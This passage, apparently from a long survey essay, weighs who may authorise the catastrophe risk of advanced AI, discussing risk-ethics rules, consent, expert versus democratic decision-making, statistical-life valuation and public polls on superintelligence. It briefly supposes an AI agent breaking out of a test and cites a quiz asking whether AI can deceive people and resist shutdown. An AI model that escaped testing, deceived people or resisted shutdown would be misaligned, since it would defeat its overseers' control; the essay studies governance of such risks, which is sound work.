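| The total benefits outweigh the total risks | A factory may endanger its neighbours if enough other people gain | Very long lives for some could justify the risk to everyone else |
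| She herself gains more than she risks | Strangers may not drive in her town | One person who would gain too little could block it |
| She gains more than she risks, or she and others run the same risk under an arrangement that benefits her | Driving passes, but many factories fail | Little changes, since everyone already shares the risk and each must still gain |
| The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A factory passes if she benefits from other factories elsewhere | It passes if she comes out slightly ahead, however much others get |
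| That system is also equitable | A system that leaves the dangerous jobs to an underclass fails | It passes only if she also gets a fair share of the benefits |

Hansson settles on the last rule as a preliminary proposal. It replaces the question of whether a risk is acceptable with the question of whether it is acceptable to expose a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to that risk. A developer would have to show that the arrangement was good for Ms Smith and fair to her, however large the benefits to the world.

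Suppose Ms Smith has 40 years left to live, and successful AI would give her only two more because she can't afford the best treatments. If she cares only about her life expectancy, the gamble benefits her if the chance of catastrophe is below 2/42, or about 5 per cent. But if richer people would gain a thousand years each, Hansson's rule would probably forbid the gamble even at 3 per cent, because her share of the benefits is so unfair. The rule might permit the gamble if governments had guaranteed everyone the treatments beforehand. No such guarantee exists, so the rule gives AI companies little support.

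Extinction also doesn't fit well into a system of exchanged risks. I put up with your car and you put up with my factory because we both expect to come out ahead over a lifetime. That works for frequent, limited harms such as road accidents, which even out over many decisions. Hansson himself notes that a nuclear war could not be evened out, however many other decisions it was bundled with. An AI that kills everyone would end the exchange before most people had received the benefits they expected from it.

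Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, adds a practical test, which is to identify who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then look for ethically troubling combinations of those roles. The head of an AI company is exposed, benefits and decides, while a farmer in Malawi is exposed and may benefit but has no say in the decision. The companies' leaders would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, whereas a factory owner can live away from the pollution he causes. This counts somewhat in the companies' favour, but their leaders also stand to gain far more money and power than the farmer does.

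### From everyone's consent to a decision that binds everyone

Hansson's rule doesn't require each person's agreement, but somebody has to judge whether the system is fair. In a democracy, that raises the question of consent again, this time as consent to a government. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, asks how regulatory agencies can appeal to the consent of the governed when opinions are divided. He observes that legislation created most of these agencies, but not so that they could do whatever they please.

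Collective authorisation means that a group decides by a procedure, and the decision binds members who opposed it. Fischhoff compares imposing a risk to taking land for a road. The state may take a field from an owner who doesn't want to sell, provided it pays a fair price, because otherwise a single owner could block a road. Fischhoff thinks an orderly society needs a similarly limited right to impose risks in return for compensation. The right compensation is the benefit that people would ordinarily want for such a risk if they could neither exploit a veto nor be exploited.

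He argues that nobody should decide which kinds of risk are acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed. In practice, an agency would convene a random sample of citizens, like a jury, and help them work out which trade-offs they accept. It would then apply their general standards to particular technologies. It would disregard people with extreme attitudes, such as someone who would rather risk malnutrition than eat food with a trace of pesticide, or someone who routinely ignores free ways to be safer.

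This is a sensible way to regulate landfills. Applied to AI, it would forbid a catastrophic risk that left reasonable people in Indonesia, for example, worse off on balance, and someone would have to survey Indonesians before deciding what reasonable people there think. But compensation works badly for AI risk. The farmer who loses his field can buy another with the money he is paid, whereas the largest benefits of AI would arrive only after people had survived the risk, and victims of an extinction could not be compensated.

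When a collective decision replaces individual consent, everyone also gets the same thing, whereas the surgeon could give each of her patients what he or she wanted. If 60 per cent of the world's people agreed to a dangerous AI system, they would be imposing it on more than 3 billion others. Defeated voters usually find it easier to accept a majority's right to overrule them because they can campaign to reverse the decision later, but they couldn't do that if the system caused human extinction.

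A patient normally accepts or refuses an operation that someone else has planned, but members of the public who take part early enough can ask for a different plan, such as a slower one or one that develops medical AI and leaves superintelligence for later. Because so much depends on the alternatives, this may be worth more to them than a right to refuse whatever a company proposes.

### People who did not agree to wait

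A woman dying of cancer could make the same argument against delaying AI. If AI would soon have cured her, the people who delay it are exposing her to death without asking whether she agrees to wait. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is persuasive in large part because of patients like her. On this view, building AI and refusing to build it either both require everyone's agreement or neither does.

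One reply is Thomson's view that nobody has a claim to be saved. In her example, a mother leaves her baby on a stranger's doorstep on a freezing night, hoping that he will take it in. He has gone to bed, unaware of the baby, and finds it dead in the morning. Thomson thinks that he ought to have done something to save it, in the sense of "ought" that ignores what he knew, but that he infringed no claim of the baby's. The man whose light switch burned his neighbour did infringe a claim, although he was equally blameless. If doing and allowing differ in this way, a company infringes people's claims if it kills them with AI, but infringes no claims if it simply declines to build it.

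That reply covers less than it seems to. Thomson also accepts that people can cause harm by failing to act. A railway worker who forgets to throw a switch at four o'clock, when it is his job to do so, causes the deaths in the crash that follows. A health ministry has duties to sick people that a stranger on a doorstep does not. A government that bans AI also does more than decline to help. It is like the householder stopping a neighbour from bringing the baby indoors, which few people would describe as merely allowing the baby to die.

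It also matters why he held the neighbour back. Suppose an ambulance driver can reach a dying patient in time only by driving through a crowd. A police officer who stops her is interfering with a rescue, but he is protecting the people it would endanger. The patient's wish to live gives the driver a strong reason to hurry and to look for another road, but it doesn't give her permission to run over pedestrians. Similarly, the woman with cancer can accept any risk for herself, but she can't accept it on her neighbours' behalf. There would be a good case for letting her have a dangerous treatment if it endangered only the patients who took it.

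The deaths that delay would cause don't show that a company may launch without anyone's agreement. People who see no moral difference between killing and letting die should conclude that launching and waiting both impose deaths on people who haven't agreed to them, and that both need authorisation from somebody other than the company. People who do see a difference can set a higher standard for launching, but a government that bans a life-saving technology still owes a justification to the people who are dying.

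Everyone has to live under one policy or the other while the public decides. Waiting by default would lose lives that AI could have saved. At Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 62 million people would die during a year of consultation. If AI would have saved all of them, which is the assumption most favourable to going ahead, the year would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many of the people now alive. A realistic threshold would be lower, because AI would take time to prevent any deaths and could not prevent them all. A year of work that cut the risk by a tenth would meet the 0.8-point threshold for somebody who thinks the risk is 10 per cent, but no amount of work could meet it for somebody who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent. Many people will prefer waiting as the default because a government can end a pause at any time.

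### Who counts as exposed?

Political theorists often defend democracy with the *all-affected principle*, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A say is weaker than a veto, so the principle doesn't lead to stalemate. It also applies across borders, so people in Malawi should have a say as well as people in California, even though no company near Malawi builds advanced AI.

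The main difficulty is that who is affected depends on what is decided. When a county chooses where to put a landfill, for example, the people affected are those near the chosen site, so the county can't know whom to ask until it has decided. It could consult everyone whom any of the options might affect, but then whoever lists the options also determines who has a say. Adding the option of shipping the waste abroad would give foreigners a say. If every conceivable option counts, nearly everyone in the world has a say in nearly everything.

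Fischhoff offers a partial solution for ordinary technologies. Before weighing risks and benefits, his agency would find out which risks are so small that people want nothing in return for accepting them. It could then leave out everyone whose exposure is below that level, which would often greatly shorten the list of people to consider.

For AI catastrophe, the difficulty is much less serious, at least among people now alive. Launching superintelligence could kill any of them, and waiting could deprive any of them of a cure, so the same 8 billion people are affected even if options are added or removed. But the principle doesn't establish how much of a say each person should have. The young have more years to lose in a catastrophe, while the old are more likely to die during a delay. They could get equal votes because they are equals, or unequal votes because their stakes differ.

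More than 2 billion of the people exposed are children. Parents can consent to an operation on a young child, provided they act for the child's benefit. A father who agreed to a dangerous operation on his healthy daughter because it might extend his own life would be abusing that power. Adults who vote to launch AI early to extend their own lives could be doing something similar to their children, unless the children also gain enough to justify their risk. The children might well gain, since they too will grow old, but they could often get the same benefit from a later and safer launch.

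Future generations can't agree to anything, and they again raise the main difficulty with the all-affected principle, which is that the decision itself affects who will exist. If AI destroys humanity, future generations will never exist, so it isn't obvious that anyone in them has been wronged. If humanity survives, different people will be born depending on whether AI is launched now or in fifty years, because the timing will change who meets and has children.

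Fischhoff mentions two ways to take future people into account. One is to let present people express their concern for others. For example, the neighbours of a landfill might tolerate a somewhat higher risk to avoid sending the waste to a poor country. The other is to calculate the consequences for future individuals directly. He expected this to be manageable because most costs and benefits become vanishingly small in the distant future. That assumption is reasonable for a landfill, but the loss from extinction grows with every generation that would have lived.

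## Should experts decide anyway because they would decide better?

People can have a right to a say in a decision and still make it badly. This is usually acceptable, because a voter who backs a foolish housing policy can change her mind at the next election. But if letting the public decide about superintelligence raised the chance of human extinction by even one percentage point, the expected death toll would rise by 80 million. Many people would think a fair procedure doesn't justify that.

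The *technocratic objection* is the argument that experts should decide because the public would decide badly. Someone who holds this view can admit that a toxicologist is no wiser than her neighbours about which risks are worth taking, and still expect fewer people to die if she decides. Its defenders have argued that people misjudge probabilities, that everyone has a right to competent decisions, that analysts can calculate what the public wants without asking it, and that nobody can judge values without understanding the facts.

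### Do people misjudge risks too badly to decide?

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, the American judge Stephen Breyer (1995) argued that regulators were spending enormous sums on small dangers. In his account, a frightened public pressed Congress to act, Congress wrote strict laws, and agencies enforced them with little sense of proportion. One review of the book describes sewage rules that would save one life every five years but cause two extra cancer deaths every year, because they encouraged people to burn the waste. According to another, some of the benzene rules would cost about $180 million for each death they prevented, and the most expensive regulation on Breyer's list would cost $5.7 trillion per death prevented. Breyer wanted an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to bring some order to these regulations.

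In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supported the argument with psychology. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. If an outcome is frightening enough, they may ignore its probability. Sunstein wanted experts to regulate risks using cost-benefit analysis, with some protection from pressure by politicians. He also suggested that when a tiny risk alarms the public, an official's best response may be to "change the subject".

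Such mistakes can distort people's judgments about whether a risk is acceptable, as well as their estimates of its size. People who learn only that a technology is dangerous tend to conclude that it is also less useful. Someone who gives the same answer whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 doesn't have a cutoff that policymakers could follow.

In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that Sunstein had left out culture. He pictured the ordinary person as an "irrational weigher", who tries to add up costs and benefits but gets the sum wrong. Kahan and his colleagues thought people's sense of danger often reflected their idea of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts big business is more likely to think industrial pollution is dangerous than someone who admires it. An expert who dismisses such fears as errors may therefore be overruling people's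 values too.

In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan accepts that experts know more about the size of risks, but he thinks they have "no special insight" into the values that laws should express. He gives the example of nuclear waste. Some people dislike nuclear power partly because they think leaving poisonous waste to later generations reflects badly on us. An analyst who calculates the chance that those generations will find a way to deal with the waste hasn't answered that objection.

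A fear can also reflect a value that deserves no respect. Kahan asks whether surgical patients should be told if their surgeon has HIV. A patient who accepts the much larger risks of the operation, but not the risk of catching HIV, may be prejudiced against people he associates with AIDS.

Sunstein answered that cultural influence on people's factual beliefs was mostly another source of factual error. He wrote that officials should not neglect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan quotes this reply in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), where he looks back on ten years of research he and others did to test it. If careless thinking caused these disagreements, careful thinkers should disagree less. Kahan and the other researchers found that the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided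 on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

In one experiment, participants had to work out what a table of made-up results showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers did better. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped a lot if the correct answer suited the participant's politics, and hardly at all if it didn't. People who know more science do tend to agree with scientists on subjects that have not become political battles, such as food colouring and radiation from mobile phones.

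These results complicate the case for either group, because an expert who reasons carefully or a citizen who has read a long briefing may just be better at defending what they already believed.

In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) insisted that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views of risk as faulty reasoning. But they conceded that they had overstated their case if they had seemed to want the law to respect every such view, however false. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sunstein is right that a government needn't act on a false belief just because many people hold it. But as Kahan and Slovic rightly point out, the government can't learn what those people would then want just by correcting the belief.

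Suppose a woman wants to ban superintelligence because she thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and the best available estimate is 5 per cent. If she would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, she would stop supporting the ban once she believed the better estimate. If she would accept no more than 1 per cent, the correction would make no difference. An official who ignores her because she got the number wrong can't tell whether correcting it would change her mind. A surgeon faces the same problem when a patient refuses an operation because he overestimates its dangers, and she should give him the right figure and ask again.

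With AI, the official also has no agreed figure to give. Breyer complained about small dangers that worried the public more than the experts, but many AI researchers are themselves very worried about AI. It is also unclear whether the public would overestimate or underestimate the danger. People who judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example may worry too little about extinction, since nobody can remember one.

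### Do people have a right to competent decisions?

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues that voters' mistakes wrong the people who have to live with them. He imagines one jury that ignores the trial, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even if the jury happens to be right. He concludes that when a decision could drastically change people's lives and they can't escape it, they have a right to have it made competently by competent people.

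Brennan applies this principle to elections. Voters choose governments that can take away other people's property, freedom and lives, so he would give the vote only to citizens who know enough, perhaps those who pass an exam. He calls this a moderate form of *epistocracy*, a system in which people need knowledge to hold political power. His principle seems to suit AI especially well, because launching superintelligence could kill everyone and nobody could opt out.

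David Estlund, another philosopher, breaks the usual argument for epistocracy into three claims in *Democratic Authority* (2008): that some political questions have correct answers, that some people know more of those answers than others, and that their knowledge justifies giving them power over everyone else. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the last. Brennan summarises his objection as "You may know better, but who made you boss?" A nutritionist, for example, may know exactly what you should eat, but she has no right to force you to eat it.

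Brennan replies that he wants only to stop incompetent people from being the boss, not to make experts the boss, and that we can disqualify some people without deciding who should rule instead. This is a fair answer to Estlund, but it gives AI experts a much weaker claim to decide than the technocratic objection did. If a government excluded everyone who knew nothing about AI, it would still have to decide who among the rest should choose and whether they had any right to.

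Brennan's principle could also exclude some experts. It requires decision-makers to be morally reasonable as well as informed, partly because, he argues, it is unjust to expose people to undue risk. A company that launched a dangerous system mainly to beat a rival could well be disqualified, even if its engineers were highly skilled.

Brennan's comparison with juries is a strange argument for expert rule, because jurors don't need to be experts. American courts choose potential jurors at random and dismiss some of those who seem biased or incapable. The jurors need to pay attention and keep an open mind. A pathologist may be the only person in the courtroom who understands how a drug killed the victim. She explains it to the jury and the other side cross-examines her, but the twelve jurors decide whether the defendant is guilty, even if they had never heard of the drug before that week.

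Estlund also objects that any way of distributing political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about where competence begins. They might suspect, too, that those who pass an exam share some bias it doesn't detect. An exam on machine learning would favour people who chose to work on AI, many of whom presumably chose it because they expected good things from it. Some would lose a lot of money if the risk were judged unacceptable. Brennan accepts that such objections may make restricted voting unjust, but he thinks it is less unjust than rule by the incompetent. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* argues that Brennan has not shown that today's voters are incompetent in the relevant way, and that his remedy has the same injustices he finds in democracy.

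The political scientist Robert Dahl examined the closest historical parallel in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He used the old word "guardianship" for rule by a small group whose knowledge and virtue supposedly fit them to govern. In his own abridgement of the book, Dahl writes that such guardians would need the moral knowledge to understand what the public good is, knowledge of how to achieve it, and both the ability and the will to pursue it.

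Dahl's main point was that technical knowledge doesn't give people moral knowledge. A physicist can calculate how many people a warhead would kill in Moscow, but she can't learn from physics whether a government may threaten to kill them to prevent a war. Similarly, the staff of an AI company know far more than most people about how their systems work, but there is no particular reason to think they know more about what humanity should risk. Competition also gives them reasons to pursue something other than the public good.

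A supporter of guardianship could answer that a few officials and officers have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945, and that nobody has fought a nuclear war. This record is only partly reassuring. No nuclear power has let its citizens make the main decisions, so we can't compare the results, and careless guardians could also have gone eighty years without a disaster if they were fairly lucky.

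Some people object to guardianship even when it works. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes Kennette Benedict, who draws on Dahl to argue that leaving policy to leaders and officials conflicts with the principle of equality. She suspects that leaders discourage participation because they expect citizens to decide badly. But giving the decision to one country's voters would not make everyone equal either. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because its weapons might kill foreigners who have no say. American voters would also be guardians, and rather badly informed ones, for people in countries such as Malawi.

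### Could analysts calculate what the public would accept?

Some experts would willingly follow the public's values without asking the public to vote. If analysts can measure what people care about, they can combine those measurements with the best risk estimates to work out what people would choose if they understood the facts. This would answer both Kahan's complaint that experts ignore values and Sunstein's that the public ignores probabilities.

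Chauncey Starr made an early attempt in his 1969 article by inferring what people wanted from what they did, a method economists call *revealed preference*. He measured an activity's danger in deaths per hour of exposure, and its benefit by how much people spent on it or earned from it. Besides the thousandfold gap between chosen and imposed risks, he found that the risk people put up with rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so if an activity became twice as valuable, people would apparently put up with eight times the danger.

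But people may put up with a risk and still think it too high. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and others asked people in Oregon directly about thirty activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power, and the respondents thought most of the risks should be lower.

Economists now rely more on the *value of a statistical life*, which they often calculate from wages. Suppose that 10,000 workers each take a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying that year, and each gets an extra $1,000 for it. On average one of them will die. Together they have received $10 million, so analysts put the value of a statistical life at

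$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

The $10 million is the total people want in return for taking small risks that add up to one expected death. No worker has agreed to die for that amount. A regulator can use the figure to choose between safety rules. A rule that costs $2 million for each death it prevents is probably a bargain, while the benzene rules on Breyer's list cost 18 times too much. This is a reasonable way to compare guard rails with smoke alarms, and it respects the workers' own judgments more than letting an official pick a number would.

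Using the pay workers accept for risk works much less well for extinction, because each worker is pricing a small risk to himself. Someone who wants $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would, if the price rose in proportion, accept $1 million for a 1 in 10 chance and $10 million for certain death. Hardly anyone would take the last offer, and economists don't claim that they would. Hubinger estimates the risk from AI at more than 10 per cent within a decade, which is well outside the range of risks for which people have shown what payment they would accept.

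The figure also leaves out the difference between separate deaths and everyone dying together, as Jones and Bostrom did. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 10,000 workers died at once, the expected number of deaths would still be one, and analysts who only multiply probability by deaths would value that risk the same as 10,000 separate risks to individual workers. We can't infer from the workers' wages how much they care about the difference, because nobody offered them a choice between the two.

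The figure gives odd results when applied to the world's 8 billion people. It would value their lives at $80 quadrillion, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction would cost $800 trillion, or about seven years of world output. Humanity couldn't pay this and has nobody else to pay it to. By the same arithmetic, a $100 billion product would justify a one in a million chance of killing everyone, since that chance would cost only $80 billion.

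Using $10 million for everyone is already generous, because it is an American figure and people in poor countries usually accept danger for less money. If analysts used the wages that people in Malawi accept, they would value a life there at a small fraction of a life in California. But if a man takes a dangerous job because his children are hungry and he has no better option, that doesn't show he cares less about dying.

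No market puts a price on the chance of extinction, either. Insurance and betting markets can't, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Wages at AI companies don't show what people would want in return for the risk, because an engineer who turns down a job at Anthropic is in as much danger from its systems as one who accepts it. Interest rates might offer some evidence, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, but rates also depend on growth, government borrowing and much else.

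Analysts could survey people instead of watching their behavior, describing several chances of extinction and asking how much money, or how many extra years of life, would make each one worth accepting. Economists already use such surveys to value reductions in pollution and other public goods, and some people refuse to name a price, say zero, or give an enormous sum. Researchers usually discard these answers as protests. In a survey about extinction, that could mean excluding everyone who thinks humanity's survival is not for sale, a value that a government would surely want to know about. The remaining answers would be open to the same mistakes about probability that made Sunstein prefer experts.

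Even if all these problems were solved, the analysts would have a range of answers and no rule for choosing among them. In Jones's model, people with low risk aversion would accept a one in three chance of extinction, and people with high risk aversion only a one in fifty chance.

### If facts and values are tangled, must the same people judge both?

Douglas's pathologists could not classify unclear slides without considering which mistake would be worse, so risk estimates contain some value judgments. It is also hard to judge what is worth risking without knowing a good deal about the facts. One could conclude that the same people must judge both the facts and the values, and that they should be engineers, who already have values like everybody else, because citizens can't quickly learn machine learning.

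In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later writings, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose a society's aims and how to trade them off against each other, and that legislators, officials and experts then look for the means of achieving them. He thinks citizens are equals in choosing the aims, and that experts serve citizens much as a builder serves the person who will live in the house.

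A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing can still tell whether she got the two bathrooms she asked for, but experts on AI or the economy could more easily pursue their own aims unnoticed. Christiano relies partly on people with overlapping knowledge to catch this. Few voters can follow a technical paper on AI safety, but specialists in neighbouring fields can, political staff can follow those specialists, and politicians can follow their staff. Rival parties and interest groups also have a reason to look for experts who disagree with the government's experts.

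The weak point is that citizens can't choose their aims well without knowing what is possible. Suppose a woman wants cures for the diseases of old age within her lifetime and also wants the lowest possible chance of human extinction. Experts tell her that a fast AI programme would produce the cures in 15 years with a 5 per cent chance of extinction, while a slow one would take 40 years with a 1 per cent chance. (These figures are invented.) She finds out only then that her aims conflict, and by how much. The experts couldn't have chosen between the programmes from her original aims alone.

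She may also care about the means. If the slow programme could work only with government inspections of every large data centre, she might object to the inspections. She and the experts therefore have to go back and forth, much as the 1996 National Research Council committee recommended.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk worries more about what experts tell citizens. *Politics and Expertise* (2021) proposes several ways to open scientific advice to public scrutiny. She argues that advisory committees should publish their disagreements and doubts, because a committee that presents a single agreed view may have settled a question of values in private. Citizens should also have more say over which research receives public money, since they can't draw on studies that were never done. Pamuk also wants to revive the *science court*, in which experts on opposite sides of a dispute question each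 other in public. In earlier versions, scientists were the judges and ruled only on questions of fact, whereas in hers ordinary citizens hear the case and judge what the government should do.

All three would be useful for AI. Field's two groups of experts disagreed about whether people could control AI, and a committee that averaged their views might report a moderate risk that neither group believed in. In a science court, a sceptic would have to explain why people could always switch off a dangerous system, and a pessimist would have to say what evidence would make him less afraid.

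In court, an articulate expert can beat a correct one, and giving both sides equal time may make a fringe view look respectable. Citizens on a panel who watch two engineers argue about a technical detail may have no idea who is right. They are more likely to notice when one engineer avoids a question, or when the two agree about the facts but disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

Anyone who thinks the same people must judge both facts and values should also hesitate to choose engineers. If the two can't be separated, someone who judges values poorly will also judge the risk poorly. According to Dahl, technical knowledge alone would not be enough even for the technical part of the job.

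### Are there experts on values?

Perhaps the government should add moral philosophers to the committee. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that philosophers have an advantage in moral questions because they are practiced at finding bad arguments, understand the concepts, and have more time than other people to think about the problems. Economists, by contrast, are skilled at working out what follows from a set of values when resources are limited.

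The argument over Bostrom's model showed that these skills are real. His simple calculation can be read as approving a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people. Someone who likes the calculation but hates that result has learned something about her own values that she might not have noticed without a philosopher's help.

But the specialists disagree about the values that matter most here. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government discounted the welfare of future people by only 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, preferred a rate of about 1.5 per cent. The welfare of somebody living in a hundred years therefore counts for about 90 per cent as much as ours at Stern's rate and about 23 per cent at Nordhaus's. Neither economist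 had made an arithmetic mistake. Nordhaus thought the rate should be consistent with how people actually save and invest, while Stern thought it was wrong to care less about people just because they are born later.

Their disagreement shows that a government can't avoid a value judgment by appointing an expert on values. Whoever chose Stern or Nordhaus to advise on AI would largely be deciding how much future people count. There may still be a right answer, since physicists disagree too, but physicists can often settle an argument with an experiment that both sides accept, and no such experiment exists for the discount rate. An election or a legislature doesn't discover the correct rate either, but it gives the people who lose the argument a reason to accept the result for now.

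Agreement among moral experts would be better evidence. If utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and philosophers who put individual rights first all condemned a gamble, a legislature should be very reluctant to permit it. They might well agree about a large risk taken only for profit, but they are much less likely to agree about a 1 per cent risk taken to cure most diseases, which is closer to the decision governments may face.

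### Giving experts power that citizens can take back

The argument that experts would decide better is a good one against a snap referendum. If people vote on superintelligence after a week of frightening films and company advertisements, the result may be a poor guide to what they would accept on reflection. A government that wants to know should give them the competing estimates, a chance to question the people who made them, and time to think, as courts do for jurors deciding a single case.

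The objection also supports delegating many decisions to experts. The British government tells the Bank of England to keep inflation at 2 per cent, and a committee of specialists sets interest rates to achieve it. Few people want to vote on interest rates every month. Dahl accepted such delegation as long as citizens kept the final say over the decisions they delegated. A legislature could similarly set a risk threshold for AI and appoint specialists to judge whether each new system met it. If an AI agent broke out of a test, the specialists would have to act before the public could be consulted.

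AI companies don't operate under this arrangement today. The Bank's committee members don't own a business that profits from a particular interest rate, and Parliament can change their instructions. AI companies decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept because they were the first to build the systems, not because anyone delegated the decision to them.

The power to overrule experts is also useless after a system they allowed has caused human extinction. A legislature might therefore let its experts halt a system on their own authority, but require them to get its permission before anyone launches a system whose risk they can't show to be below the threshold.

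## What would count as public acceptance of AI risk, and what have publics said?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon as a supporter. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, about one for every 110,000 people in the world.

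These conditions roughly separate estimating a risk from accepting it, since scientists would estimate the risk and the public would decide whether to go ahead. The word "safely" blurs this distinction. As Lowrance pointed out, a thing is safe only if people judge its risks acceptable, so scientists who agreed that superintelligence was safe would already have made a value judgment. The statement works better if scientists have to agree on how small the risk is, and the public then has to agree that it is small enough. People might also refuse for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as not wanting machines to take their jobs.

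The statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or specify which public has to agree, how large a share of it, or how agreement would be measured. Its supporters also differ about how much the condition matters. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" and doesn't mention the public. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants the public to have "a much stronger say".

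*Public acceptance* means that a public has agreed to a risk through a procedure that also allowed it to refuse. Similarly, a patient who signs a consent form after an operation hasn't consented, because they could no longer refuse. Agreement in an opinion poll isn't acceptance in this sense, because companies don't have to stop if respondents say no, but a poll can show whether a public would be likely to agree if given the choice.

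### What pollsters ask about AI

Pollsters ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, how worried they are, what rules they want and, rarely, how much risk they would accept in return for a benefit. Campaigners often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25 per cent of 3,543 Australians believed that AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20 per cent in 2023. People could reasonably agree with that whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two, and their agreement does not show whether they would accept the risk.

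Pollsters more often ask about worry than acceptance. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, found that 50 per cent of 5,023 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited. A year later, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found that 56 per cent were more concerned and 18 per cent more excited. These figures don't measure acceptance, because people can worry about a risk and still accept it.

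People can also worry about something they rarely think about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and his co-authors recommend campaigning on everyday harms because they want more people to demand regulation. This may well be good campaigning, but a majority assembled this way would have objected to unemployment and to chatbots that harm children, without considering how much risk of extinction to accept.

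The broadest recent study of what AI rules people want is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers varied these features to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

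People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preference for safety was clear in six countries, though modest in India, and in China it was too weak to rule out chance. People with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety than everyone else, which matters because such people usually make the decisions. However, the experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results don't show what people think about the risk of human extinction.

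The Future of Life Institute's own poll is more relevant. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "superhuman AI", which is much the same as superintelligence, and asked how it should be developed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 64 per cent of respondents as "not bought in". These were the 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the 34 per cent who would wait for confirmation that it was controllable and safe. Another 16 per cent were "bought in", because they would leave development to normal business or speed it up, and 16 per cent were ambiguous.

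The institute's leaders overstated these findings. In the press release, its president, Max Tegmark, claims that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted only the 5 per cent who support unregulated development, so his figure includes people with no firm opinion. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, complains that AI developers have not been "asking humanity if this is OK", and adds, "We did", but the institute asked only 2,000 Americans. Its main result also doesn't show how much risk the public would accept, because the 34 per cent who would wait for proof of safety didn't have to say what level of safety would be enough.

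The respondents' choice of decision-makers weakens the poll as support for popular rule. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the leading answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. The question's wording leaves open whether respondents wanted scientists only to estimate the risk or were also willing to let them decide whether to take it.

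In the same poll, among the quarter of respondents who knew most about what AI can do, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. This result counts less against the technocratic objection than it seems to, because the quiz that measured respondents' knowledge included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. People who already thought of AI as dangerous were more likely to get those questions right.

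### How much risk would people accept?

Very few researchers have asked people what chance of catastrophe they would accept for a stated benefit. Noetel (2026) describes one such survey in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Half of the 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

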